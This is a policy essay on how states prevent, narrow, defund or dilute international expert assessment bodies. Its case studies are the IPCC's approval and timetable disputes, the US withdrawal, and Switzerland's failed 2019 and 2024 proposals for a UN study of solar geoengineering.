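# International expert bodies on contested technologies: how states block them and what this means for AI

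## How expert assessment bodies are created and where states can stop them

An international assessment body is a group of experts with a mandate to report what is known, disputed and unknown about a subject. It has no power to regulate. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the usual model. Governments and scientists have sought similar assessments of solar geoengineering (methods of cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight), agricultural biotechnology, nuclear war and artificial intelligence, and some states have resisted in each field.

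The states that resist are often interested states, meaning they stand to gain or lose from an assessment's findings. They can do more than vote against an assessment body. A state blocks such a body by preventing its creation, staffing or funding, by keeping it from getting evidence or reaching an audience, or by narrowing its scope until it cannot do its task.

### What an assessment body does

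Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006), in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, define an assessment as a formal effort to gather selected knowledge and publish it in a form that decision makers can use. "Formal" means that outsiders can tell who took part, what the product is and which authority issued it. Unlike the technical advice that experts give a government in private, an assessment is published. Designs vary widely within this definition. Some bodies carry out new research, while others only evaluate existing work. Some disband after one report. Members may represent governments or serve in a personal capacity, speaking for no government or employer.

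An assessment body can tell negotiators that a chemical damages the ozone layer, but the negotiators remain free to do nothing about it. Unlike a regulator, it cannot issue binding rules or penalise those who break them. Unlike an inspectorate, such as the safeguards inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency, it does not visit sites to check whether operators follow existing rules. It is also not a forum where delegates negotiate what their states will commit to do.

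The line between assessment and policy advice is less clear. At a European Environment Agency workshop, written up by Noelle Eckley, participants disagreed over whether assessments should recommend action. Some wanted to keep science apart from policy, while others thought that framing a problem always suggests an answer. One compromise was to set out the options already under consideration and assess the effects of each.

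### Sponsors and the mandate

Each of the 193 member states has one vote in the United Nations General Assembly. Only a member state or the Assembly's president can submit a proposal, according to the United Nations' *Action Phase*, a guide to Assembly procedure for organisers of student simulations. Scientists who want an expert panel therefore need a government to sponsor it. A state that objects can most easily block the panel before the proposal is public, by talking the sponsor out of it or persuading likely co-sponsors not to join. The sponsor can also withdraw a draft later, at any time before the Assembly decides on it, as long as no other state has proposed an amendment. Another state may then reintroduce the text, so withdrawal ends the proposal only if no other state is willing to sponsor it.

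The draft contains the mandate, which sets out what the body may study, for whom and by what procedure. A state that objects to the body can greatly weaken it at this stage while appearing cooperative, by offering its consent in return for a narrower subject, a shorter term or a ban on recommendations. For example, states might propose a panel to study whether a new pesticide harms human health, and an objector might get the mandate limited to crop yields. The panel would still exist and issue reports, but it would not address the health question.

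If negotiation fails, an objecting state can use formal procedures. Under the United Nations' *Rules of Procedure*, the Assembly votes on amendments before it votes on the draft, beginning with the amendment furthest in substance from the original. Any delegation may also ask for a separate vote on part of a text. The Assembly can therefore adopt a draft after removing the paragraph that gave the panel a broad mandate.

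### The decision

There is little doubt that the Assembly has the general power to create a panel. Article 13 of the United Nations Charter directs it to initiate studies, and Article 22 allows it to establish the subsidiary organs it finds necessary. A state that objects to the panel's subject can still move that the Assembly lacks the competence to adopt the draft, and members must decide that motion before they vote on the draft. It can also move to adjourn the debate, and members vote on that motion immediately after at most two further speakers on each side. Both motions need a majority, so they are of little use to a state acting alone.

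A lone objector has the most influence when decisions are made by consensus, meaning that a text is adopted if no state formally objects. According to the United Nations guide *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, the General Assembly adopts roughly 80 percent of its resolutions this way. Consensus is weaker than unanimity because a state can let a text through even if it dislikes parts of it. But there is no consensus if even one of the 193 member states asks for a vote.

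Much depends on the voting rule, as an invented example shows. An organisation of 100 states votes on a draft that would create an assessment body, with 60 in favour, 32 against and 8 abstaining. Like the General Assembly, it counts only states that vote yes or no as "present and voting", so the total used to calculate the majority is 92.

| Rule | What the draft needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | No formal objection | Fails, because 32 states object |
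| Simple majority | More than half of 92, so 47 votes | Passes with 60 |
| Two-thirds majority | At least two-thirds of 92, so 62 votes | Fails, because 60 of 92 is 65.2% |

Under the two-thirds rule, the yes votes must be at least double the no votes. Sixty is less than twice 32, so the draft falls just short. The sponsors could rescue it by winning over four of the abstaining states (64 to 32). They could also persuade two opponents to abstain (60 to 30), which is usually easier to ask of a government. Each additional no vote that an objector secures offsets two yes votes.

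States may also disagree about which rule applies. Article 18 of the Charter requires a two-thirds majority for "important questions", which include budgetary questions and recommendations on the maintenance of international peace and security. Other questions need a simple majority, and the Assembly can add new categories to the two-thirds list by a simple majority. If an objector gets a study treated as a security matter, the number of votes needed in the example rises from 47 to 62.

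How far a lone state can push under consensus depends on whether the rules allow a vote. In organisations that never vote, such as the G7 and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations according to the United Nations guide, each member has the equivalent of a veto. Where a vote is allowed, a delegation that holds out too long risks the majority calling one, winning it, and withdrawing the concessions it had offered to reach agreement. Other states that gained something from the compromise text therefore have a reason to press the holdout to give way. Sponsors can add to the pressure with a recorded vote, which any delegation may request and which makes each state's choice public.

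Yet sponsors hesitate to create a panel by majority vote over a state's objection, because they may still need that state's help. Assembly resolutions are non-binding recommendations, and according to the United Nations guide on decisions, states that did not vote for a resolution are less likely to carry it out.

### Members, money and evidence

The mandate may let governments, the UN Secretary-General or scientific academies choose the experts. If governments nominate them, an interested state can put forward people whose conclusions it can predict, or nominate nobody and later complain that the panel is unbalanced. Even without an obstructive state, Clark and colleagues write, organisers face a choice between the scientists with the greatest expertise and those with somewhat less whose views the intended users trust.

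Funding a new body requires a further decision, which has its own rules. No committee may recommend a resolution that involves spending unless the Secretary-General has supplied a cost estimate, and the Assembly may not vote on it until its budget committee, the Fifth Committee, has had the chance to state the effect on the UN budget. According to a presentation from UNITAR, the UN's training institute, the Fifth Committee can decide by vote but in practice aims for consensus. A state without the votes to stop a panel can therefore object again there, where the custom of seeking consensus gives it more leverage. Budgetary questions also fall under the two-thirds rule, so the 60 states in the example could create the body by simple majority and then fail to pass its budget if no state changed sides.

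Voluntary contributions avoid this problem but make the panel dependent on its donors, who may also be interested parties. A state can also pay its UN dues late. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, it loses its General Assembly vote only once its arrears equal what it owed for the preceding two full years.

States and companies can also weaken an assessment body by withholding evidence. The body cannot compel disclosure, so it relies on published research and whatever governments and companies choose to share. This matters little for subjects that university scientists study openly. But when the important data are in military archives or company laboratories, a state or company can keep them from the panel without giving a reason. This may be the hardest way of weakening a panel to detect, because readers of the report cannot tell what evidence the panel never received.

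### The report and its reception

Many assessments come with a summary for policymakers, a short version that officials are more likely to read than the full text. In some bodies, governments must approve this summary. Under the strictest procedure, line-by-line approval, their delegates must agree on every sentence, so a state that failed to prevent a panel's creation can still object to individual sentences in its summary. When a body publishes on its authors' authority alone, a state that objects can only dissent publicly or ignore the result.

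Governments can ignore even a well-reviewed report. The United Nations Environment Programme presented the Global Biodiversity Assessment in November 1995, at a conference of the parties to the biodiversity treaty. It ran to more than 1,000 pages and drew on over 1,500 scientists, with authors from more than 80 countries, and reviewers generally praised it. Cash and Clark (2001) report in *From Science to Policy* that the treaty's parties largely ignored it and that some countries, particularly developing ones, were hostile to it. One participating scientist said it "sank like a lead balloon". The organisers had kept it independent of the treaty to protect it from politics, at a time when some parties refused to condone any outside assessment.

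Obstruction only partly explains the failure. Critics also found that the assessment gave too much space to matters of no use to policy, and that its organisers had talked too little with its intended readers. Cash and Clark contrast it with the 1985 ozone assessment, which appeared when the main actors in the coming negotiations wanted an authoritative account of the science.

### Why a state may oppose a study

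A government has reason to prevent a finding if it expects to dislike the rules that might follow. Clark and colleagues conclude that science can prompt governments to open negotiations, and their project credits a 1985 assessment made at Villach, Austria, with transforming the politics of climate change after earlier assessments had failed to. The same project found that many assessments changed little. Even so, a modest chance that regulation will cause a large loss is enough reason for an exporter of a profitable product to oppose a study.

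Opponents of a technology can also object to a study of it, because they fear that the study will make the technology respectable. When governments ask experts to compare ways of using a technology, they suggest that using it is an option, and research funding and further meetings may follow. In the opponents' view, commissioning the study does the harm, and even a critical report would not undo it. A state that wants to use a technology and a state that wants to ban it may therefore both vote against creating an expert panel, for opposite reasons.

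Other objections concern the forum. A state may argue that the organisation lacks competence, for instance because the matter falls within domestic jurisdiction, which Article 2(7) of the Charter protects. It may argue that the question belongs to the Security Council, since under Article 12 the Assembly may not make recommendations on a dispute or situation that the Council is handling unless the Council asks. Or it may say that a new panel would duplicate another institution's work. Duplication is a real problem. By 2003 large global environmental assessments were under way on at least a dozen issues, often drawing on scientists who had other work to do. Clark and colleagues also suggest, from only one or two cases, that competing sources of information affect how much influence an assessment has.

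Any of these arguments can be sincere or tactical, and the wording rarely shows which. A state is forum shifting when it argues that a question belongs in another institution because it expects a better result there. A state's conduct offers some evidence of its motives. A government that objects to duplication is probably sincere if it then supports and funds the existing body. Sincerity is less likely when a government names a better forum and then opposes the study there too. Conduct can still mislead, because ministries within one government may disagree and send different instructions to different delegations.

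States' particular arguments against an expert body often rest on distrust. Clark and colleagues describe a long tradition in international relations research according to which governments assume that other governments produce information to gain an advantage. A state that thinks this way will see a foreign-led panel as a tool of the countries that lead it, however good its science.

### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

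Scholars commonly judge assessments by three standards that address this distrust as well as the quality of the science. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) drew them from a literature review, workshops with practitioners and case studies of water management, El Niño forecasting, agricultural research and fisheries. An assessment is credible if its users find the information scientifically plausible and technically adequate. It is relevant, or "salient" in the paper's terms, if it bears on a choice they face and arrives in time. It is legitimate if they think the process was fair and unbiased and took proper account of the concerns of those affected.

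All three are judgements, so one government can rate a report highly and another rate it poorly. Few ministers can check a climate model or a toxicology study themselves, so they judge credibility by who wrote the report and the record of the organisation behind it.

Cash and colleagues argue that an assessment must meet a minimum on all three standards at once, for several audiences, and that doing well on one does not make up for falling short on another. They do not say where the minimum lies, and they note that it varies between issues and over time, so their scheme is better for diagnosing a failure than for predicting one. Their case studies also dealt mainly with farmers, fishers and resource managers who wanted usable information, a less hostile setting than a dispute in which a government wants the study to fail.

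The standards can conflict. Inviting officials to help set the questions makes a report more relevant, but it can reduce credibility if readers suspect that politics shaped the science. Isolating the scientists protects credibility but makes the report less relevant, as happened with the biodiversity assessment. Wider participation can make the process fairer, but it can also blur the subject until the report no longer answers any particular user's question. Sometimes one change helps meet all three standards. Scientists from developing countries who join a panel dominated by rich countries may bring knowledge it lacked, and so improve its relevance, credibility and fairness.

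An objector can exploit these tensions. Cash and colleagues quote related research finding that opponents of an assessment's implications play up uncertainty and disagreement to damage its credibility. A state can also demand, in the name of fairness, that governments approve the text, and then dismiss the approved text as political. Organisers who give way on one standard may give their opponent an argument on another, and Cash and colleagues found no formula for balancing them.

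## The climate panel: objections from inside an established body

The United Nations Environment Programme and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather and climate agency, founded the IPCC in 1988. Its members are 195 governments. It does no research of its own. Every five to seven years, hundreds of unpaid scientists assess the published literature in three reports, on the physical science, on impacts and adaptation, and on mitigation (limiting warming), and governments approve a summary of each. It is the oldest panel of its kind, so states that oppose a separate study of solar geoengineering can name it as the proper forum, and people who want an assessment of AI often propose copying it. Its members include oil exporters and large emitters, which can object at every stage of its work.

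### Why governments wanted a panel of their own

The scientists who met at Villach in 1985 took part in a personal capacity, so governments could treat their warning as private opinion. *Context and Early Origins of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Agrawala 1998) traces the IPCC partly to a compromise among United States government agencies, which disagreed about how seriously to take the Villach warning and settled on an assessment run by governments. The historian Spencer Weart writes in *The Discovery of Global Warming* that conservatives in the Reagan administration feared what independent scientists might call for and preferred a body that governments controlled.

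Bert Bolin, the Swedish meteorologist who became the panel's first chair, wanted government membership for a different reason. According to Bill Hare, a former IPCC lead author interviewed in Living on Earth's *US Leaves Top Climate Science Body* (2026), Bolin thought that if all governments had to sit in one room and agree on a summary of the science, none could later claim that it had not known or did not agree. So the same procedure appealed both to people who wanted to commit governments to the science and to people who wanted to restrain the scientists.

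### From outline to accepted report

Work on a report begins with scoping, in which selected experts draft an outline that governments must agree to in plenary, the full meeting of the panel. A topic that governments strike out may still appear in a chapter, but its inclusion is no longer guaranteed. Governments agreed the outlines for the current seventh assessment in Hangzhou, China, in February 2025. Diana Ürge-Vorsatz, a vice-chair of the panel, complained afterwards that terms including "Paris Agreement" and "fossil fuels" had been questioned, replaced or deleted in the working documents, according to Portfolio's *Óriási károkat okozhat Trump lépése a globális klímaügynek* (2025).

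Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors, and the Bureau, a committee of scientists elected by governments, chooses among them. A government that nominates nobody does not necessarily keep its scientists out. When the United States took no part in nominations for the seventh assessment, a network of American universities put scientists forward instead. States have more influence over the Bureau itself. In 2001 an ExxonMobil lobbyist asked the White House whether it could have the panel's chair, Robert Watson, replaced. The next year the Bush administration backed Rajendra Pachauri against Watson, and Pachauri won the vote.

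Outside experts review the first draft, and governments join them for the second. Authors must respond to every comment, so a government can make a lot of work for them at this stage, but it cannot force them to change the text. The panel later publishes the comments and responses, so readers can see what each government asked for.

Delegates then approve the summary line by line, with the authors in the room, which usually takes most of a week. When delegates can't agree, a smaller contact group tries to find wording that everyone can accept. The authors can refuse a change that contradicts the underlying chapters, so a government has little chance of inserting a false statement. It can get a statement deleted much more easily, because leaving something out of the summary doesn't contradict the chapters.

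Governments review the full report less closely than the summary. They accept it as a whole, which under the panel's rules means that they consider it comprehensive, objective and balanced without having debated its text. Authors may then adjust chapters for consistency with the approved summary, and critics have used such changes to attack the panel. In Madrid in 1995, governments approved a sentence about a "discernible human influence on global climate" over Saudi and Kuwaiti resistance. Ben Santer, the lead author responsible, revised his chapter after the meeting, and the physicist Frederick Seitz accused the panel in the *Wall Street Journal* of corrupting peer review.

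The panel's principles call for members to make every effort to reach consensus. If they can't agree on a procedural question, they can vote under the WMO's regulations, but they can't use a vote to settle a disagreement about a report. A dissenting government can ask the panel to record its view of the report, but chairs try very hard to avoid this, which gives the objector leverage.

### The 2014 mitigation summary

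Governments met in Berlin in April 2014 to approve the summary of the fifth assessment's mitigation report. The experts' draft included figures that sorted countries into the World Bank's four income groups and showed each group's emissions. Emissions had risen fastest in the upper-middle-income group, which includes China. The 1992 climate treaty instead separates a list of mostly rich states, which have heavier duties, from everyone else. Several developing countries feared that rich states would use the new grouping in the coming negotiations to shift duties onto them. Delegates could not agree, so the figures and the accompanying text came out of the summary but stayed in the underlying report.

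Within weeks, Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had coordinated the chapter on international cooperation, published a letter of complaint titled *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* He had sat in the contact group on his part of the summary. By his account, delegates removed almost three-quarters of the text, including nearly all the explanations and examples, because they could all agree only on wording that made no government uncomfortable. One or two countries were sometimes enough to remove a sentence. Stavins suggested that the result should be called a "Summary by Policymakers", but he did not blame the delegates, whose job was to defend their governments' interests.

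Other contributors to the report were less sure that governments had suppressed science. *Political Implications of Data Presentation* (Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha 2014) points out that there is no neutral way to group countries. A chart of recent growth by income group draws attention to China, while a chart of emissions per person or since 1850 draws attention to the United States and Europe. All three can be accurate. *Getting Serious About Categorizing Countries* (Victor, Gerlagh and Baiocchi 2014) calls for researchers to develop better groupings.

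These arguments explain the loss of the figures better than they explain why delegates cut from Stavins's section ordinary findings about how climate agreements work. Both losses concerned who should act and through which agreements, the questions on which negotiators most wanted help.

### How much approval changes a summary

Berlin was an unusual case, according to the most thorough study. Katharine Mach and colleagues (2016), in *A Multistage Crucible of Revision and Approval Shapes IPCC Policymaker Summaries*, compared draft summaries from recent assessments with the versions that governments approved. They also tracked one summary through every round of revision and sorted the changes by purpose. The summaries grew by between 17 and 53 percent during government review and approval, but shrank where a subject was politically sensitive and delegates failed to agree. In the summary the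 team tracked, the authors made most of the changes before the plenary opened, in response to written comments and mainly for clarity and rigour. Delegates' changes during the plenary tended to add examples, policy relevance and more nuanced expert judgement.

The study calls for some caution because members of the team had helped run the working group whose summary they followed. Word counts are also a poor measure of strength, since added qualifications can make a sentence longer but weaker. Still, the study shows that governments do not routinely shorten summaries.

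The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency (2010) compared summaries with chapters more directly in *Assessing an IPCC Assessment*, after errors were found in the 2007 report on impacts. The agency traced the summaries' statements about regional impacts back to the chapters behind them. It found no significant errors in the summaries' conclusions, though it criticised weak sourcing in places. It also found that the summaries concentrated on harmful impacts without making that choice clear enough to readers. That emphasis is hard to reconcile with the idea that government approval always tones down the science, although the agency was checking accuracy and did not try to separate the governments' influence from the authors'.

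Neither study can show what readers lose when delegates delete the most contested paragraph from an otherwise intact document. Hare thinks some softening is unavoidable, and told Living on Earth that no intergovernmental body will produce a very sharp assessment of risk short of "an absolute catastrophe".

### The 1.5°C report and the word "welcome"

Defenders of line-by-line approval accept that it makes the summary somewhat less sharp, but argue that it secures the commitment Bolin wanted from governments. The Friends World Committee for Consultation (2025), a Quaker body that observes the panel's meetings, says the governments' adoption of the summary establishes "a line of accountability".

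In October 2018, governments meeting in South Korea approved the summary of an IPCC special report on warming of 1.5°C, which the parties to the climate treaty had requested. At the treaty conference in Katowice, Poland, that December, most countries wanted the treaty's scientific advisory body to "welcome" the report, but the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would agree only to "note" it. The advisory body works by consensus, so the four could block the text, and the session ended without any conclusion on the report. The US State Department said that welcoming the report would amount to endorsing it. American officials had said in October that accepting the report did not mean endorsing its findings.

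Approval had therefore not bound these governments very tightly. Two months after the panel approved the summary by consensus, they were free to distance themselves from it in a different forum. But they gained little by doing so. The full conference later welcomed the report's "timely completion", a compromise that avoided mentioning the findings. The summary remained published with all governments' approval, and the 1.5°C target became more prominent in climate politics over the following years.

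### The timetable of the seventh assessment

Since 2024 the main dispute has been over when governments will receive the science. Under the Paris Agreement, governments review their collective progress every five years in a global stocktake. The next one ends in November 2028 at COP33, that year's treaty conference, and is meant to guide national emissions targets and climate finance. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on physical science, told Reuters that the panel normally approves a timetable in minutes, according to *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026). This time governments failed to approve one at six meetings in a row, the last in Addis Ababa in October 2026.

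They left Addis Ababa with four options. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the options and their dates.

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation | Reports ready before COP33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 | 3 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 | 2 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 | 1 |
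| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 | 3 |

Countries disagree about when to publish the reports on damage and on remedies, but not about the report on physical science, which is due by May 2028 under every option. Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, Iran, Iraq, Algeria, Syria and Belarus supported publishing both disputed reports in 2029, according to Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026). European countries, small island states and the least developed countries want them in time for COP33.

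The states that favour 2029 make a serious case. India argues that scientists in developing countries need time to take part properly, and that the panel exists to inform the world about global warming in general, with the stocktake only one of many uses for its work. Saudi Arabia objects to overlapping reviews that small government teams cannot handle, and to a plan "driven by the political priorities of a select group". The concern about participation is not limited to oil powers, since Kenya shares it. India also noted that the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028, when no more than one report would be ready under any of the four options. The early timetable would therefore help the ministers at COP33 much more than the experts who do the technical work beforehand.

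Even so, the countries with the fewest scientists and the smallest delegations are mostly on the other side. The least developed countries say the delay hurts them. Zambia proposed keeping the 2028 date and protecting participation in other ways, by avoiding overlapping reviews and giving more support. In Addis Ababa, governments also discussed paying for two delegates from each developing country instead of one, according to UA.News' *IPCC scientists continue AR7 work despite deadlock*, but the idea failed along with the budget and the timetable. The session ran past its scheduled end, and some delegates from developing countries and small islands had to leave to catch their flights. Some governments are probably objecting sincerely and others tactically.

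The panel's procedures have favoured delay. At the March 2026 meeting in Bangkok, Saudi Arabia insisted that the timetable was a "substantive" matter for the panel to decide by consensus, not a "procedural" one for the Bureau, according to the Third World Network. Under the panel's principles, only procedural questions can go to a vote, so a handful of states can prevent a decision indefinitely as long as members treat the timetable as substantive.

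The states opposed to 2028 publication were less successful on the budget. The Addis Ababa meeting also ended without one, which threatened to halt the panel's work at the end of the year. Governments met again online in early December and agreed on about 10 million Swiss francs for 2027. La Nación's *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos* cites a French diplomatic source who said that the opposing states had first proposed a partial budget that would have limited the panel's work, and relented when China joined a majority drawn from five continents. The account comes from one unnamed official on one side of the dispute, but it fits China's position the month before, when it supported Kenya's request for more time and resources without rejecting 2028 outright.

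The panel deferred the timetable to its next meeting, in Singapore in March 2027. Jim Skea, the panel's chair, had warned in April that the reports could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments settled the dates before the end of 2026, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). If he was right, the states that wanted 2029 have already won most of what they sought, without persuading anyone or casting a vote. The reports' authors may still finish by the end of 2028, and nearly 120 of the 664 signed an open letter promising to keep working promptly. Vautard was less optimistic. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that he called the panel's upbeat announcement of the budget deal "misleading" because work would go on under very difficult conditions.

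This long effort to delay two reports until after one conference is some of the better evidence that government approval matters. States would have less reason to fight over the date if they could easily ignore a summary they had approved.

### The United States leaves

The United States took no part in the dispute over dates in Addis Ababa because its government had decided to leave the panel. American delegates had already stayed away from the meeting in Hangzhou in February 2025. On 7 January 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). It orders all departments to take immediate steps to withdraw from 66 bodies "as soon as possible". The list includes the IPCC and the climate treaty. Trump gave no reason specific to the panel, only a general finding that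 belonging to, participating in or supporting the listed bodies was contrary to American interests.

The IPCC replied the next day that participation is voluntary and open to every member of the UN or the WMO, "with or without a formal announcement". Trump's list does not include the WMO or the United Nations Environment Programme, the panel's two founders. By the panel's account, then, a later administration could return just by sending a delegation.

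By withdrawing, the United States deprives the panel of its largest funder and gives up its own say, since an absent government cannot strike a sentence from a summary or hold up a consensus. Hare told Living on Earth that a US exit in 1995 or 2001 might have ended the IPCC, but that the panel now has enough support elsewhere to survive one. He said other governments also dislike its findings but do not feel able to leave, partly because some of their own ministries need the reports.

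## Solar geoengineering: two proposals for a study that failed, in 2019 and 2024

Solar radiation modification (SRM), or solar geoengineering, would reflect sunlight away from the Earth, for instance with particles released high in the atmosphere. Switzerland has twice asked the UN Environment Assembly, which governs the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), to order a study of SRM. It withdrew its draft both times, in March 2019 and in early 2024, after other governments had cut the request down to very little and still could not agree on it.

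### Why SRM is disputed

Climate models suggest that SRM could reduce the overall risks of climate change. Duncan McLaren and Olaf Corry, academics who attended the negotiations in both years, argue in Legal Planet's *The global conversation about solar geoengineering just changed* that these models leave out most of the political and practical problems of using SRM. Reflecting sunlight might also make some weather more severe or damage the ozone layer, and the harm could fall on countries that had no say in the decision. Many critics also fear that governments would treat SRM as a reason to keep burning fossil fuels.

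Some experts think the dangers of warming make research on SRM necessary. In Scientific American's *U.S. Blocks U.N. Resolution on Geoengineering* (2019), Daniel Bodansky, a law professor at Arizona State University, argues that it is inconsistent to call global warming humanity's biggest problem and then refuse to research a possible response because it may be risky.

Between the two Swiss proposals, a small American company, Make Sunsets, launched balloons in Mexico as an SRM experiment without the government's consent, and Mexico responded by banning such experiments. By 2024 almost every country that spoke in the negotiations seemed to regard the use of SRM as illegitimate, but they disagreed about whether to study it, who should do so and what the study should cover.

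### The rules allowed a vote

The Environment Assembly has the same 193 members as the General Assembly and meets every two years in Nairobi. Any member can submit a draft resolution. According to UNEP's *Handbook for Delegates to the United Nations Environment Assembly*, diplomats usually start negotiating the drafts in the week before the session. During the session, a "committee of the whole", open to all members, tries to reach consensus on the drafts still in dispute and sends the agreed texts to the closing plenary for adoption.

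Most of the bargaining happens in smaller groups, as McLaren and Corry describe in Legal Planet's *Countries failed to agree first steps on solar geoengineering at the UN*. Delegates read through a draft, propose additions and deletions, and put square brackets around wording they do not accept. The sponsor or the group's chairs then offer a simpler version, hoping to leave less to argue about. States with small delegations often can't follow every draft that concerns them. If strong disagreement remains near the end, the sponsor tends to withdraw the text. One country, especially a powerful one, can therefore stop a resolution by continuing to object.

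That power comes from habit, because the rules of procedure allow voting. A rule in the UN Environment Assembly's *Amendments to the rules of procedure* generally bars any proposal from being "discussed or put to the vote" unless members have received copies by the day before. In May 2016 Israel called for a vote on a draft about an environmental assessment of the Gaza Strip, which a large group of developing countries and China had sponsored. Syria countered with a motion to take no action, and the meeting paused for consultations shortly before midnight, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 27 May 2016* (2016).

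Switzerland could have asked for a vote, which sponsors of a disputed IPCC text cannot do. None of the observers' accounts mentions such a request in either year. Switzerland had practical reasons not to make one. UNEP gets 95 percent of its funding from voluntary contributions, so governments that lost the vote could have declined to pay for the study. Switzerland would also have needed a majority, which it may have had in 2019 but probably didn't have in 2024.

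### 2019: from an assessment to a compilation

At the session of 11 to 15 March 2019, Switzerland proposed that UNEP assess the state of geoengineering technologies. The term covered both SRM and the removal of carbon dioxide from the air. The experts would have examined the science and how governments did or could control the technologies. Burkina Faso, Georgia, Liechtenstein, Mali, Mexico, Micronesia, Montenegro, New Zealand, Niger and Senegal supported the draft.

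Nine experts, three of whom had watched the talks in Nairobi, gave their accounts soon afterwards in *Perspectives on the UNEA resolution* (Corry, Möller and colleagues). Ina Möller, then a doctoral researcher at Lund University, thinks Switzerland had tried to make its proposal as legitimate as possible. Switzerland has a reputation for neutrality and ran no major geoengineering research programme. Many of its partners were developing countries, and the draft neither recommended research nor condemned it. The forum was also a cautious choice, since UNEP has little power to decide anything.

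But the sponsors also hoped that the Environment Assembly would become the UN's main forum for geoengineering, Scientific American reported. A government that wanted no international control of it therefore had reason to oppose even a modest study there.

The United States and Saudi Arabia led the opposition, and Brazil joined them. These were their main objections and the changes that Switzerland and its partners offered in later drafts.

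| Objection | Change in later drafts |
|---|---|
| The IPCC is the proper forum | The text named the IPCC as the "main" and then "the primary" forum for assessment |
| A UNEP study would duplicate other work | The study became a "compilation" of existing research and UN decisions, with a warning against duplication |
| SRM and carbon removal are too different to treat together | The text recognised that the technologies differ widely in maturity, potential, cost and risk |
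| The resolution could lead to undue restrictions | The sponsors deleted a passage about the lack of multilateral control and oversight |
| A study is premature before the IPCC's next assessment, due in 2021 and 2022 | None that met the objection, since UNEP would still have delivered the compilation in 2020 |

As the draft shrank, its supporters fought to keep references to existing international decisions on geoengineering, including those under the biodiversity treaty and the London Convention on dumping at sea. They feared that a resolution that left out those decisions would weaken them. The opponents then put square brackets around the whole draft, saying it was too early for any resolution, and Switzerland withdrew it.

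Some of the objections had merit. Bodansky and Jesse Reynolds, a legal scholar at the University of California, Los Angeles, both considered the IPCC a reasonable place to assess the science, although Reynolds thought UNEP better suited to studying governance. Carbon removal carries different risks from SRM, and the IPCC had found in 2018 that the world could not hold warming to 1.5°C without a great deal of carbon removal. The United States was a leader in offering incentives for carbon removal. Matthias Honegger, a researcher who attended the talks, thinks the United States had good reason to expect that UNEP would aim to restrict both technologies.

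The objectors' conduct fits poorly with their stated concern for the IPCC. Three months earlier, the United States and Saudi Arabia had refused to welcome the panel's report on 1.5°C of warming. The panel also had little planned work on geoengineering for a new study to duplicate. Corry counted eight bullet points on geoengineering technologies among the hundreds in the outline of its next assessment.

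The United States also reversed its position on grouping the technologies. It first argued for separating SRM from carbon removal, then wanted to list both with emissions cuts and adaptation under the heading "climate strategies". Corry wondered whether this was meant to imply that geoengineering could replace emissions cuts. Joshua Horton of Harvard University quoted an unnamed source who said the United States had objected to language ruling out such a replacement.

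An earlier negotiation also suggests that the dispute was about more than the choice of forum and the risk of duplicating work. In 2016 Brazil, Cuba and others warned the Environment Assembly not to exceed its remit by taking up the Paris Agreement, and Saudi Arabia said it should not upset the balance struck in Paris. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that governments still adopted a resolution, after acknowledging the climate treaty as the main negotiating forum and calling for no duplication of work. Switzerland offered very similar reassurances in 2019 without success. The comparison is imperfect because the United States does not appear among the 2016 objectors.

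### Rival accounts of the failure

McLaren and Corry blame the United States and Saudi Arabia. In a collection by Corry and colleagues, McLaren writes that a vocal minority blocked a study most countries wanted, rejecting every attempt at compromise. He thinks these countries feared restrictions on private research and preferred the IPCC because it has no mandate to make rules. Corry notes that the two most strident objectors were big fossil fuel producers, but says he can't tell whether this was a coincidence.

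Reynolds agrees that the United States was obstinate, but he also faults the sponsors for a draft so broad that it split its potential supporters, and Bolivia and some European governments for complicating an already difficult negotiation. They wanted the preamble to invoke the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should guard against serious harm before they have full proof of it. They also wanted more emphasis on a 2010 decision under the biodiversity treaty, which critics of SRM describe as a de facto moratorium on geoengineering. The United States has never ratified that treaty, and Reynolds considers its opposition to both changes entirely predictable.

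Reynolds suspects that campaign groups seeking a ban had influenced these governments. The groups had criticised past assessments for making geoengineering respectable. McLaren thinks this overestimates the campaigners' influence. In his view, the governments that asked for precaution were genuinely uncertain about the technologies and feared that the prospect of using them would delay emissions cuts.

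Honegger's account is harder to reconcile with McLaren's, because both men were in Nairobi. Honegger writes that the United States appeared ready to accept a much shorter text without the precautionary principle, which Switzerland proposed on the last day. By his account, the European Union would not give up the principle even to get a resolution adopted. He thinks the EU was only a lukewarm supporter anyway, because it had built carbon removal into its long-term climate strategy without settling the political argument about it at home. Scientific American reported that the final version still contained the principle and that neither Bolivia nor the European governments opposed it. Honegger and Scientific American may be describing different drafts.

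Even if Honegger is right, the Europeans gave up very little by holding out. The last Swiss text would only have had UNEP report how various international organisations saw their own roles in governing the two technologies. Switzerland did not get its study because the United States and its allies had already forced the assessment of the technologies themselves out of the text. The quarrel over precaution may explain why there was no resolution at all.

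Several of the nine experts advised Switzerland to separate SRM from carbon removal in its next attempt. Horton thought that a resolution on carbon removal alone could well have passed. Sikina Jinnah, a political scientist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, suggested that UNEP coordinate the work of existing bodies instead of assembling its own experts, or that governments ask the IPCC for a special report.

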